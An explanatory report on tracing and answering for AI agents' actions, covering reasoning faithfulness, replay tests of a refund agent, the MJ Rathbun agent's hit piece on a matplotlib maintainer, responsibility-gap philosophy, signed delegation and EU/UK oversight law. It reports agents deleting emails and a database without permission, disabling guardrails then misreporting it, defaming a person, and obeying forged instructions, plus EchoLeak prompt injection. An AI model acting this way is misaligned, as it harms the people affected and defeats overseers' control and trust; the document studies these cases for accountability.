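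One likely cause is that stronger models need to write less down. According to research reviewed in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer. Otherwise it can be "performative", meaning the model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer. A strong model may well be able to decide a routine refund without written reasoning, so the paragraph in the log could have played no part in the decision.

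Davies and Bearman warn that training a model by penalising certain content in its reasoning may teach the model to hide bad intentions while it continues to misbehave. They also note that developers have reason to withhold raw reasoning, since competitors could train their own models on it. A buyer should find out before a dispute whether the supplier will provide the raw reasoning.

### Asking the agent afterwards

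After stopping the OpenClaw agent, Yue asked whether it remembered her instruction to wait for approval. It replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it", according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. But if compaction had removed the instruction, the model did not have it while deleting the emails. Yue's question restated the instruction, so the agent could have given this answer without having retained it.

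A model that answers a question about an earlier action is generating new text from the conversation. It can use whatever remains of the earlier text, but it has no access to the computation that chose the action. The wording of the question therefore strongly influences the answer, and an accusation tends to produce a confession. AI Weirdness' *chatgpt will apologize for anything* demonstrates this by confronting ChatGPT about an invented conversation in which it urged a startup to hire a giraffe as chief executive. In *Chatbot apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz argue that chatbots apologize because they echo what people say, and doubt that they are capable of a real apology.

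Self-reports can also be false in the agent's favour. OpenAI disclosed cases in which its agents disabled safety guardrails and then gave false accounts of doing so, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled safety guardrails* (2026).

Some evidence suggests that a model's behaviour and its description of that behaviour develop separately. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) reports that models given extra training in making certain decisions learned the new behaviour long before they could describe it accurately. In the meantime, they described it wrongly. If a company retrains its refund agent on a stricter policy, the agent might apply the new policy but explain its decisions using the old one.

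An agent's self-diagnosis can still suggest what to check. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database wrote, "I guessed instead of verifying", according to Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given*. It added that nobody had asked for the deletion and that it hadn't understood the command. If the log contained no check before the deletion, it could confirm that the agent had guessed, and the user's messages could confirm that nobody had asked for the deletion. The claim that the agent hadn't understood the command is untestable as it stands. None of these statements explains why a token left in a file could delete the backups, which was the fault PocketOS most needed to fix.

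### Replaying a refused refund

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) assesses models' explanations more favourably. It counts an explanation as faithful if it helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs, and finds that models' explanations do help. Explanations that help on average can still be wrong about one customer's claim, but the shop can check an explanation by using it to predict what the agent will do with a similar claim. If the agent refused the claim because the receipt was blurred, it should usually approve the same claim with a sharp receipt.

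To test this, the shop restores a copy of the system to the moment before the decision, disconnected from the bank so that no money moves. It runs the claim 100 times unchanged and 100 times with each of three changes. Suppose the results are:

| Version of the claim | Refusals in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 88 |
| Sharp copy of the receipt | 84 |
| Another foreign-looking name | 86 |
| Common local name | 31 |

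Substituting a sharp receipt prevents four refusals, which could easily be chance, so the agent's stated reason looks wrong. Substituting a common local name prevents 57. Substituting another foreign-looking name makes almost no difference, so not just any change of name would have had the same effect.

The shop has to change the name everywhere it appears, including on the receipt and in the order history. If it changed it only on the claim form, the agent might refuse because the names no longer matched.

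These results would show that the name affects how this agent treats this claim. They can't prove that the name caused the customer's refusal in the original run, because the agent sometimes refuses under the local name too. But at least 57 of the 88 refusals would not have happened under the local name, so the chance that the name caused the customer's refusal is about two in three or higher.

The unchanged runs are essential because the agent approves the original claim 12 times in 100. Someone who sharpened the receipt, ran the claim once and got an approval could easily credit the receipt. Canale and Soulis (2026) measured this effect in *ReplayRCA*, using agents in a simulated retailer's back office. When they restored each failed run to a randomly chosen step and repeated the agent's own action, without correcting anything, the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time. In one case, a model's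 proposed correction succeeded in none of five runs, while repeating the original action succeeded in three of five.

Replay should start just before the decision being explained. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) holds the earlier steps fixed and edits only what the model sees, because rerunning a whole task takes a lot of resources and the new run may differ from the original for unrelated reasons.

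Restoring the earlier state exactly is harder than it sounds. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved a test system at 24 points and restored several copies from each. The copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run at 9 of the points, or at 20 when the system's tools failed more often, because the saved files had left out the position of the random number generator. Only comparing the copies with the original run exposed this. None of the differences changed the final outcome in that test, and saving the generator's position removed them. Exact replay may be unavailable for a model that runs on a supplier's computers, so the shop would have to compare rates over many runs, as in the example. Once the supplier has withdrawn the model, the shop can't do that either.

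Changing one input at a time can miss reasons that overlap. If a blurred receipt and a claim made a week late are each enough for the agent to refuse, correcting only one will change nothing. The shop would have to correct both together. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) offers a way to divide the credit among interacting steps, but its validation used only synthetic cases.

The whole test takes 400 runs. At 20 seconds each, that is a little over two hours of computing, which is reasonable for a discrimination complaint but far too much for each of the agent's daily refusals.

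### Looking inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's internal calculations, which replay does not examine, can try to measure which parts contributed to an output. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* uses one such method to measure whether the same internal mechanisms produce a model's behaviour and its description of that behaviour. If they do, a match between the two is more than coincidence. The paper tests its measure on 32 pairs of specially trained models.

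A shop that rents its model from a supplier can't do this, because it has no access to the model's internals. Even with access, the finding would be about components of a network, and someone would have to show that a component represents "foreign-looking name" before the finding meant anything to the customer. For now, this seems more useful to a developer investigating a recurring fault than to a shop answering a complaint.

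### Analysing an incident

Finding that a name caused a refusal raises the question of why the agent was sensitive to names. Ezell and colleagues offer a framework for such investigations, modelled on those used for accidents in aviation and other industries. It treats an incident as the end of a chain of causes and sorts them into three kinds:

| Kind of factor | What it covers | Possible cause of a wrong refusal | Information needed |
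|---|---|---|---|
| System | Training data and methods, standing instructions, surrounding software | An update made the agent stricter | Change history, documentation, access to the same version |
| Contextual | The task, the tools and the available information | The order database was down, so the agent couldn't match the receipt | User messages, tool results, error reports |
| Cognitive | Observing, understanding, deciding and carrying out the action | The agent took the delivery date for the purchase date | Stated reasoning, outputs and actions |

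"Cognitive" here refers to visible flaws in the agent's actions, without assuming that it thinks as a person does. An agent that overlooks the second page of a receipt has failed to observe, and one that reads the page but confuses two dates has failed to understand. An agent might also understand everything but refuse the claim when it should have asked for a better photo, or approve the claim but enter the wrong amount.

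The cognitive error is the factor closest to the harm, but the other factors often lead to it and may be easier to fix. In Yue's case, the software's compaction was a system factor and the unusually large inbox was a contextual one. A test on a small inbox had worked well, so repeating it would not have revealed the problem.

Investigators often lack the information to trace what caused a system's action. Ezell and colleagues discuss EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant reveal private data. Public accounts show that the surrounding software failed to filter the instructions, but not whether the model mistook them for the user's own or identified them as malicious and complied anyway. To find out, investigators would need the logs and the model's reasoning, which outsiders don't have.

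Even the developer may be unable to explain why a system acted as it did. When an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering in April 2025, the company could only hypothesize that several changes, each of which had seemed beneficial, had combined badly. Some business customers also have agreements that the supplier will store none of their data, so a full investigation may be impossible unless the customer has kept its own records.

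### People misreport their reasons too

A defender of the refund agent could reply that human clerks are no better at explaining their decisions. In a 1977 experiment, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers favoured the pair on the far right, but none of them gave its position as a reason. A clerk who distrusts foreign-looking names may likewise sincerely believe that the receipt was the problem.

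This is a good argument against banning the agent just because its stated reasons are sometimes wrong, since the same standard would disqualify the clerk. It doesn't make the agent's reasons any more reliable. The clerk also has a memory of the event, which the agent may lack. She may be wrong about why she distrusted the receipt, but she can probably say whether she looked at it or phoned the customer. The agent can report what it did only if the text is still in its context.

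The agent's decisions are easier to explain than a clerk's in one respect. The shop can return the agent to the moment before it opened a claim and have it decide the same claim 100 times with a different name on it, which is impossible with a clerk. To do this, the shop must have kept the inputs and still be able to run the same version of the model.

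## Tracing an action to someone who answers for it

A shop that replays a refused refund already knows whose agent refused it, but people harmed by an agent on the open internet may not know who runs it. In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a popular charting library for the Python programming language. Someone admitted to running the agent six days later, but did so anonymously.

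### An agent nobody claimed

The agent had sent matplotlib a small change meant to make the library faster. Shambaugh refused it because the project requires a human who understands any new code and had reserved this task for beginners who wanted to learn. Willison noted at the time that the agent responded with a link to a blog post it had written about Shambaugh. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh (2026) reported that the post accused him of prejudice and insecurity, used personal information from around the internet, and presented invented details as fact.

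Shambaugh wrote four posts about the case, and the facts came out slowly:

| Date in 2026 | What Shambaugh had learned | What he still didn't know |
|---|---|---|
| 12 February, the day after the attack | The agent's account name, and that it ran on OpenClaw | Who ran it, on which model and with what instructions |
| 13 February | The agent was still active, and nobody had claimed it | Whether a person had ordered the attack |
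| Early the following week | The agent had been working day and night when it published the attack | Who ran it, and whether that person had ordered the attack |
| About 17 February | An anonymous operator's story, and the agent's personality file | Who the operator was, and whether the story was true |

Whoever deployed the agent was in theory responsible for it, but Shambaugh had no way to find that person. OpenClaw is free software that people run on their own computers, so no company could look up the owner or switch the agent off. New members needed only an unverified account on X to join Moltbook, a social network for agents.

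Shambaugh therefore tried to work out from the agent's public activity whether a person had been controlling it. He asked readers for help, and Robert Lehmann sent a spreadsheet showing how to extract the activity from GitHub, where matplotlib's developers share code. Shambaugh built on it to collect fuller data. The agent had worked from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, at regular intervals through each night. It published the attack 8 hours into this 59-hour stretch.

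Shambaugh considered the 59 hours of activity at regular intervals good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously. It is strong evidence that software was doing the work, since nobody types that regularly for that long, but much weaker evidence about who chose to attack him. An operator could have sent the agent a single instruction in the seventh hour and left it alone for the other 58.

### What the operator admitted

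In a statement that Shambaugh quotes, the operator described the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected the operator's personal data. The operator switched between models from several suppliers so that no single company could see everything the agent did.

The operator had told the agent to find bugs, fix them and submit the fixes. When the agent reported a comment from a maintainer, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator had also told it to blog often, so they could read the blog instead of getting messages. The blog was therefore the operator's main way of supervising the agent, and the attack appeared there among the other posts.

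The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before the agent published it. After the agent reported the angry reaction, the operator told it to "act more professional". Their apology to Shambaugh applied only if the experiment had "personally harmed" him, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. They did not explain why they kept the agent running for six days after the attack.

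The operator also published the agent's personality file, a page of plain English called SOUL.md. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and contained the line "Don't stand down", along with instructions to have strong opinions and not to be an asshole. OpenClaw agents can edit this file, and the operator said they didn't know when some of the more combative lines had appeared.

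Shambaugh roughly estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without the operator's instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person pretended to be an agent. Nobody has the evidence to improve on these figures much. Two facts support the first explanation. The agent produced long, error-filled posts faster than a person could have researched them, and its own copy of the personality file matched the operator's, apart from some missing lines at the end. But the operator could have invented the whole story, including the file, and could have messaged the agent at any time during the 59 hours.

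Two records could resolve most of the uncertainty. A complete log of the operator's messages would show whether they ordered the attack, and a dated history of the personality file would show who wrote the combative lines. If either record exists, the operator probably has it, and they have an obvious reason to play down their own part. The model suppliers may have fragments, but the operator had set up the system so that no supplier had the whole conversation.

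Shambaugh had suggested that the owner prove ownership by sending him a unique code and then posting the same code from one of the agent's accounts. This would have shown that the sender controlled the account, but not who the sender was or what they had told the agent to do.

In the same week, the technology news site Ars Technica covered the story using quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to Shambaugh. The site admitted the error within days, and the reporter apologised and took responsibility. Shambaugh considers this an example of accountability working, because readers knew whom to be angry with and the publication had a reputation to repair. Nobody could put similar pressure on the owner of MJ Rathbun.

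### Matthias's responsibility gap

Finding the operator might not have been enough. Suppose the missing records turned up and proved that the operator neither ordered the attack nor expected it. Some philosophers would say that nobody could then fairly be held responsible. This is called a responsibility gap, and the classic argument for it comes from Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*. It runs roughly as follows:

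1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which includes being able to predict its behaviour.
2. The maker of an ordinary machine decides how it will behave, and the operator runs it as instructed, so one of them has that control.
3. A learning machine's behaviour depends on its experience, so neither the maker nor the operator can predict it, even in principle.
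4. Neither of them therefore has enough control to be responsible for what it does.

Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't bridge.

The third step fits MJ Rathbun quite well. Its models probably weren't learning as they ran, but it could rewrite its own personality file, and a language model can respond differently to the same input anyway.

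The problem is the move from the third step to the fourth, because "predict" can mean two things. A manager who has tested the refund agent can't predict which of tomorrow's claims it will get wrong, but she can predict that it will get about 100 wrong. She decided to accept that number, so she is responsible for it, much as a factory owner is responsible for a known rate of defects. MJ Rathbun's operator could hardly have predicted an attack on Shambaugh in particular. But they had given an agent a public blog and told it to answer criticism without asking them, so it was fairly likely to publish something unpleasant about a real person at some point.

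This doesn't get rid of every gap. Suppose the refund agent refuses more claims from people with foreign-looking names. If other shops had reported the same bias and an afternoon's testing would have revealed it, the manager is at fault for not testing. If nobody could reasonably have thought of the test, no one is at fault. Such cases seem to be rarer than Matthias's argument implies, and each published incident makes them rarer still, because the next operator can foresee the same kind of harm.

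Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) applies a similar argument to weapons that choose their own targets, and draws a stronger conclusion. Sparrow starts from the principle that a war can be fought justly only if somebody can be held responsible for the deaths in it. Suppose an autonomous weapon kills soldiers who were surrendering. Sparrow considers three candidates:

- **The programmer.** If she warned the army that the weapon might choose wrong targets, and the army used it anyway, blaming her seems unfair. The more autonomous the weapon is, the less her design determines what it does.
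- **The commanding officer.** He gave the order to deploy it, but he didn't choose the target. Blaming him becomes less fair as the weapon makes more of the decision.
- **The weapon.** Holding it responsible would require being able to punish it, and a machine that can't suffer can't be punished.

Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unethical because none of the three can fairly be held responsible. Matthias, by contrast, thinks we will have to live with this gap in responsibility.

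Officers already accept responsibility for weapons they can't fully control, such as artillery shells that land off target. Sparrow thinks this is fair for today's guided weapons but argues that it stops being fair once a machine really chooses for itself. His conclusion wouldn't follow for a refund shop, even if responsibility were just as hard to assign, because the stakes are so much lower. Nobody thinks it is unethical to settle a $40 claim just because no one could be punished for a mistake.

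### Four gaps, and what a record can do about them

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that people debating responsibility for AI have treated several different problems as one. Separating these problems makes it easier to see where better records would help.

| Gap | Who is missing | What a good record can do |
|---|---|---|
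| Culpability | Someone who can fairly be blamed or punished | Reveal hidden fault, but not create fault where there was none |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain the action to the people it affected | Provide the evidence for an explanation |
| Public accountability | Someone who can explain it to a court, parliament or other public body | Provide most of what that body needs, if it can obtain the record |
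| Active responsibility | Someone who recognises a duty to prevent harm and is able to act on it | Very little, except by encouraging people to take care |

Matthias and Sparrow describe the culpability gap. In the MJ Rathbun case, the message log might have closed it by proving that the operator ordered the attack. It might equally have shown that the operator was merely careless, or had taken every reasonable precaution. So a perfect record can confirm that a culpability gap exists. This is still useful, because outsiders can't otherwise tell a harm that is nobody's fault from one where the person responsible has hidden the evidence.

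The refund shop can use its log to show a customer which receipt and which rule the agent used, and it can replay the decision to test whether her name made a difference. But moral accountability requires somebody at the shop to do this work and then talk to her, because a link to the log would give her evidence and leave her to work out the explanation herself.

Records help most with public accountability. A dated copy of the rules and settings in Michigan's fraud program would probably have shown outsiders what went wrong, as long as a court or auditor had the power to demand it.

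Active responsibility concerns what people do before any harm occurs. MJ Rathbun's operator took care to keep the agent away from their own personal data but was apparently much less careful about what it might do to strangers. A log alone would not have changed this, but an operator who expected the log to lead back to them might have been more careful. This is one reason to attach a person's name to an agent before it starts work.

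As a remedy, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose designing the whole system of people and machines for "meaningful human control". The system should respond to the reasons that matter to the people concerned, and at least one person involved in designing or using it should understand what it can do and accept their responsibility for it. A company could keep excellent records without meeting either condition.

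### Taking responsibility without being to blame

Trystan Goetze, in *Mind the Gap* (2022), accepts that the designers of an autonomous system may not be blameworthy for what it does, but argues that they should take responsibility anyway. Goetze builds on the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. We would still expect the driver to feel differently from a bystander, and we would think badly of him if he simply drove on. Goetze holds that computing professionals are similarly "morally entangled" with their systems, because the systems are products of their work.

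On this view, if the refund agent has an unforeseeable bias, its designers would owe customers an explanation, an apology and help with the repair, without having to confess to wrongdoing. This could also make it easier to find out what happened, since people are more willing to come forward when doing so isn't an admission of guilt. Shambaugh seems to have understood this when he told the unknown owner in his first post that he wasn't upset and that they could contact him anonymously.

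One weakness of this idea is that nobody can be made to feel entangled. Another is that modern agents have many designers. MJ Rathbun depended on OpenClaw's developers, several model suppliers and whoever wrote the personality file, and if all of them are entangled, each can wait for the others to apologise. A careless company could also use the idea to present harm as bad luck and make a comfortable apology for it.

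Still, Goetze's reasoning offers a standard that doesn't depend on whether MJ Rathbun's operator ordered the attack, which nobody can establish. Either way, the operator could have stopped the agent, taken the post down and apologised without conditions. If we extend Goetze's reasoning from designers to operators, this operator fell short.

Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*, ask whether a developer, deployer or user can avoid liability by pointing to the system's autonomy. The law can require someone to pay without proof that they were at fault, so a victim can be compensated even when no one can be blamed.

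### The moral crumple zone

An organisation worried about a responsibility gap may assign responsibility to whoever is nearest. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator of a highly automated system may take the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

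One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel went out when the control system signaled the valve to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed. Misled about the state of the reactor, they cut back the emergency cooling water. It was easy to call this operator error, although the panel's designers had not given the operators a light that showed whether the valve was actually closed.

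The refund shop could create a crumple zone without meaning to. Suppose it appoints one person to approve all 10,000 of the agent's daily decisions. In an eight-hour day, she would have 2.9 seconds for each. The log would contain her signed approval for every decision, and an investigator who trusted it would conclude that she had agreed to every wrong refusal.

A fuller record would protect her. If the log also showed how long each claim was on her screen, what information the screen displayed and whether she had the power to refuse, an investigator could see that the shop never gave her a real chance to catch the error. The same details would support blaming a reviewer who had three minutes, the full file and the authority to refuse, but clicked "approve" without reading anything.

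### Explaining errors against assigning responsibility

Giving the reviewer a larger part in each decision makes errors easier to explain but responsibility harder to assign, according to Chiodo and colleagues. They borrow from the theory of computation, which classifies programs by how they may consult an outside source of answers. In the simplest arrangement, the human only monitors the process and can affect the result only by stopping it. In the next, the human answers one question after the machine has done its work. In the most involved, the human may answer many questions along the way, and each answer affects what the machine does next.

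In the second arrangement, an agent handling refunds might assess a claim and ask a manager, "Refuse this claim, yes or no?" If she says yes, she clearly made the final decision. But an error is hard to explain, because everything that led to the recommendation happened inside the model.

In the third arrangement, the agent asks her whether the receipt looks genuine, then whether the damage is covered, then whether to make an exception for a late claim. If the refusal is wrong, an investigator can go through her answers and may find the step that failed. But responsibility is now harder to assign. Perhaps all her answers were correct, but the agent never asked whether the customer had been in hospital when the deadline passed. She didn't know there was a question to ask, and the designers didn't decide which questions the agent would ask about this claim.

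Good records reduce the trade-off but don't remove it. They can show who contributed what, including the questions the agent chose, but not how to divide responsibility between a manager who answered three questions and a designer whose system left out a fourth. The shop should decide before it starts whether the manager is responsible for the whole decision or only for her own answers.

### A named owner and an agent identifier

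The easiest precaution is to name one person who answers for each agent. For the refund agent, this would be someone who approved its purpose, can switch it off and receives the complaints about it. This fails if she leaves the company and nobody replaces her, so the shop could have the agent's permissions expire unless a current employee renews them every three months. It also fails if she is named as responsible but can't switch the agent off, because she would then take the blame for harm she had no power to stop.

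Outsiders need a way to trace an agent to its owner. An agent identifier is a label that an agent presents when it acts, much like a car's number plate. A useful one would refer to a particular running copy of the agent, because the name "OpenClaw" applies to software on a great many computers. After his own experience, Shambaugh called for rules on identifying agents and tracing their owners, which platforms would have to enforce. *Agents of Chaos*, a study of how AI agents fail in practice, notes that NIST, the US standards agency, announced an initiative in February 2026 whose priorities include agent identity and authorisation.

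Number plates work because the police can stop a car that doesn't have one. Someone who wants to use an agent for harassment will leave the identifier off or have the agent pose as a person, so a platform that requires identifiers has to be able to tell unlabelled agents from people. This is difficult and will get harder. Identifiers are more dependable where the agent needs something from the other side. For example, a bank can refuse to make a payment for an agent it can't identify. They are less dependable for something like a blog post, which anybody can publish.

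Identifiers can also go out of date. MJ Rathbun kept the same account name while its operator changed the model behind it, and its personality file may have changed too. To find out which version attacked Shambaugh, an investigator would need an identifier linked to a dated record of the model and instructions in use on 11 February.

There are good reasons not to publish every owner's name. Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location and kept them to himself because he didn't want to start a witch hunt. A platform could verify the owner privately and disclose the name only to a court or an independent complaints body. People could still run agents under a pseudonym, and someone with a serious complaint would have a way to reach them. However, the platform would then hold a list of names that hackers could steal or a government could misuse.

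### Signed delegation

An identifier shows whose agent acted, but not whether anyone authorised the action. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), Tobin South and colleagues propose extending the systems people already use to log in to websites, so that a user can give an agent limited authority that others can check.

Suppose the manager, J. Ortiz, signs a statement that the refund agent may pay up to $300 on claim R-55120 before 6 p.m. The refund agent uses a payment agent run by another company, so it signs a second statement allowing the payment agent to pay $300 to the customer's original card within the next hour. Before paying, the bank checks that both signatures are genuine, that neither statement has expired, and that the second allows nothing the first did not. If the payment agent tries to pay $3,000 or use a different card, the bank refuses.

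The signed statements also record the delegation chain, the sequence of people, agents and tools that an instruction passed through before it became an action. An investigator can follow this chain back from the payment to Ortiz.

This can fail in several ways even when every signature is valid:

- **Somebody steals a key.** A thief who has Ortiz's key can sign as Ortiz, and the chain will lead to the wrong person.
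- **The authority is too broad.** The token that let an agent delete PocketOS's database was genuine, but it allowed far more than the task required. Signing it would have made no difference.
- **The authority is too vague.** MJ Rathbun's instructions to fix bugs and blog about its work neither allowed nor forbade writing about a named person.
- **The limits don't add up.** If an agent may pay $200 without approval, and it gives five helpers authority to pay $200 each on the same claim, each statement is within the limit but the total is $1,000. Somebody has to keep a running total for the claim.
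- **The agent takes orders from the wrong person.** A forged message could persuade an agent with valid authority to misuse it.

The last of these happened in the *Agents of Chaos* study, in which twenty researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents that had email accounts, file access and the ability to run commands. Some agents obeyed people who were not their owners, and the researchers found that people could fake an identity. In such a case, the signed chain would lead to the owner, who had granted the authority but had not given the order. An investigator would also need the messages the agent received and evidence of who sent each one.

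### When several companies share one decision

The chain from an action to whoever answers for it is hardest to record when it crosses company boundaries. Srinivasan (2026) describes an increasingly common arrangement in which a primary agent splits a user's request into parts and hands them to specialised agents, often built by different companies. Srinivasan argues that emerging liability rules assume a single agent and are already out of date.

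Suppose the refund shop's agent sends a claim to a fraud-checking agent at a second company, which sends the receipt to an image-analysis agent at a third. The third company's agent reports a 60% chance of forgery. The second company's agent passes this on as "high risk", and the shop's agent refuses the claim. The shop's log records only "high risk". Each company can truthfully say that its own part worked as intended, yet a customer with a genuine receipt has lost $300 because the agents turned a weak suspicion into a firm finding.

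A shared claim number would let an investigator match the three logs, but each company would also have to sign what it received and what it passed on. The investigator could then see the 60% next to the "high risk" it turned into. Before sending the first claim, the shop should require each supplier by contract to keep these records for a minimum period and hand them over.

A long chain of records breaks easily, even when everyone means well. If four companies are involved and each has a 90% chance of still having a usable record, the chance that the whole chain survives is about 66% (0.9⁴), assuming the companies lose records independently. MJ Rathbun's operator deliberately made this problem worse by spreading the agent's work across suppliers, so that only the operator could have reconstructed the chain.

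The customer shouldn't have to reconstruct any of this. She dealt with the shop, so the shop can agree to answer to her for the whole decision, pay her the $300, and then use the records to work out with its suppliers who should bear the cost. If a record is missing, she will already have her money while the companies argue over the loss.

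## Legal duties to oversee, record, explain and disclose

A shop can choose to answer to its customers for its agent's decisions, but the law requires other organisations to oversee automated decisions, keep records of them, explain them or hand over evidence about them. These duties come from several statutes, which cover different systems and take effect on different dates.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is the most detailed law on these duties. Its heaviest duties apply to two groups of "high-risk" AI systems. Annex III of the Act (Council of the EU, 2024) lists sensitive uses such as sorting job applicants, scoring borrowers and deciding who gets public benefits. Annex I covers AI in products that already need safety checks, such as lifts and medical devices. The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. The refund shop would be a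 deployer, but neither annex covers shop refunds, so its agent isn't high-risk and the AI Act duties described below wouldn't apply to the shop.

### What applies in December 2026

EU lawmakers postponed much of this in July 2026. They explained in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

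| Duty | Where it comes from | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Not to make significant decisions solely by machine, with exceptions | GDPR, Article 22 | In force since May 2018 |
| To give safeguards to people subject to such decisions in the UK | Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | In force since 5 February 2026 |
| To design for human oversight and assign people to it | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Postponed to 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
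| To log events and keep the logs | AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Postponed to the same dates |
| To explain a decision to the person affected | AI Act, Article 86 | Applies since 2 August 2026, with doubtful effect |
| To report serious incidents | AI Act, Article 73 | Applies since 2 August 2026, with doubtful effect |
| To disclose evidence in court | Product Liability Directive, Articles 9 and 10 | Covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026 |

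The postponement makes the effect of Articles 73 and 86 uncertain. Both are outside the postponed part of the Act, and the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* still gives 2 August 2026 as that article's starting date. But both cover only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed. A company that receives a request under Article 86 this month could reply that no system is legally high-risk yet, and the text doesn't settle whether that reply is right.

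The Act will also exempt operators of high-risk systems put on the market before the new dates, unless the system's design later changes significantly. An agent whose supplier keeps replacing the underlying model might lose this exemption quickly, though the European Union doesn't define a significant change in terms of model replacement. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect, but the deadline for older systems intended for public authorities is 2 August 2030.

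In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the changes more cosmetic than real. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that lawmakers postponed this problem when they could have fixed it.

### Oversight

The oldest of these rules applies to automated decisions about people, whether or not AI makes them. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal effects for a person or affect her in a similarly significant way. The prohibition does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with her, a law authorises it, or she has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must let her have a person intervene, give her view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must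 include suitable safeguards.

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay. SCHUFA argued that banks made the lending decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it, so an organisation can't count on avoiding Article 22 by adding a person who nearly always follows the system's output.

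The UK inherited the same article and has loosened it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations can make solely automated decisions on most legal grounds for using personal data. Tighter restrictions remain where a decision relies on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. The organisation must tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. A decision counts as solely automated if no human had "meaningful" involvement in it.

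The UK change moves human review from before the decision to after a complaint. If only one in twenty wrongly refused customers complains, no one reviews the other nineteen refusals. EU law has the same weakness wherever one of its exceptions applies, but in UK law it now affects many more decisions.

The AI Act's oversight duty is mainly about design. The current wording, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and halt the system with a stop button or something similar. The provider must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces.

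Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each decision, so a human on the loop can satisfy it. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list, where the deployer can't act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration and border control.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. If the deployer has reason to think that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. Once this rule applies, a deployer would break it by keeping such a system running while looking for the fault, as Knight Capital did.

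### The nominal reviewer

Critics object that legal duties to oversee AI systems will mostly produce reviewers who do little actual reviewing. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the Act relies on human oversight without evidence that it works.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. The policies may then make matters worse by giving agencies a false sense of security about flawed tools and letting agencies and vendors avoid answering for the harm. Green would require agencies to show that their form of oversight works before adopting a tool.

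Yan's participants blocked about 60% of overreaching actions, which is some evidence that human oversight can work. But the testers who approved 86% of dangerous commands are a serious problem for anyone relying on Article 14. Adding a second reviewer wouldn't solve it, because two such testers working independently, each able to veto a command, would stop only about 25% of the dangerous ones (1 − 0.864²).

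The duty of human oversight can be defended even if reviewers don't catch most errors. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, traces the idea to principles that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted in 2019. Those principles present oversight as a way to deal with misuse and with uses outside a system's intended purpose. For example, an overseer could notice, without checking individual doses, that a hospital is using an adult dosing tool on children. The duty also ensures that someone has the power to stop the system when complaints come in, which Michigan's claimants would have valued.

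The wording is also stricter than the objection implies. A reviewer with 2.9 seconds per decision can't oversee those decisions "effectively", and a reviewer without the authority to refuse does not meet the requirements of Article 26.

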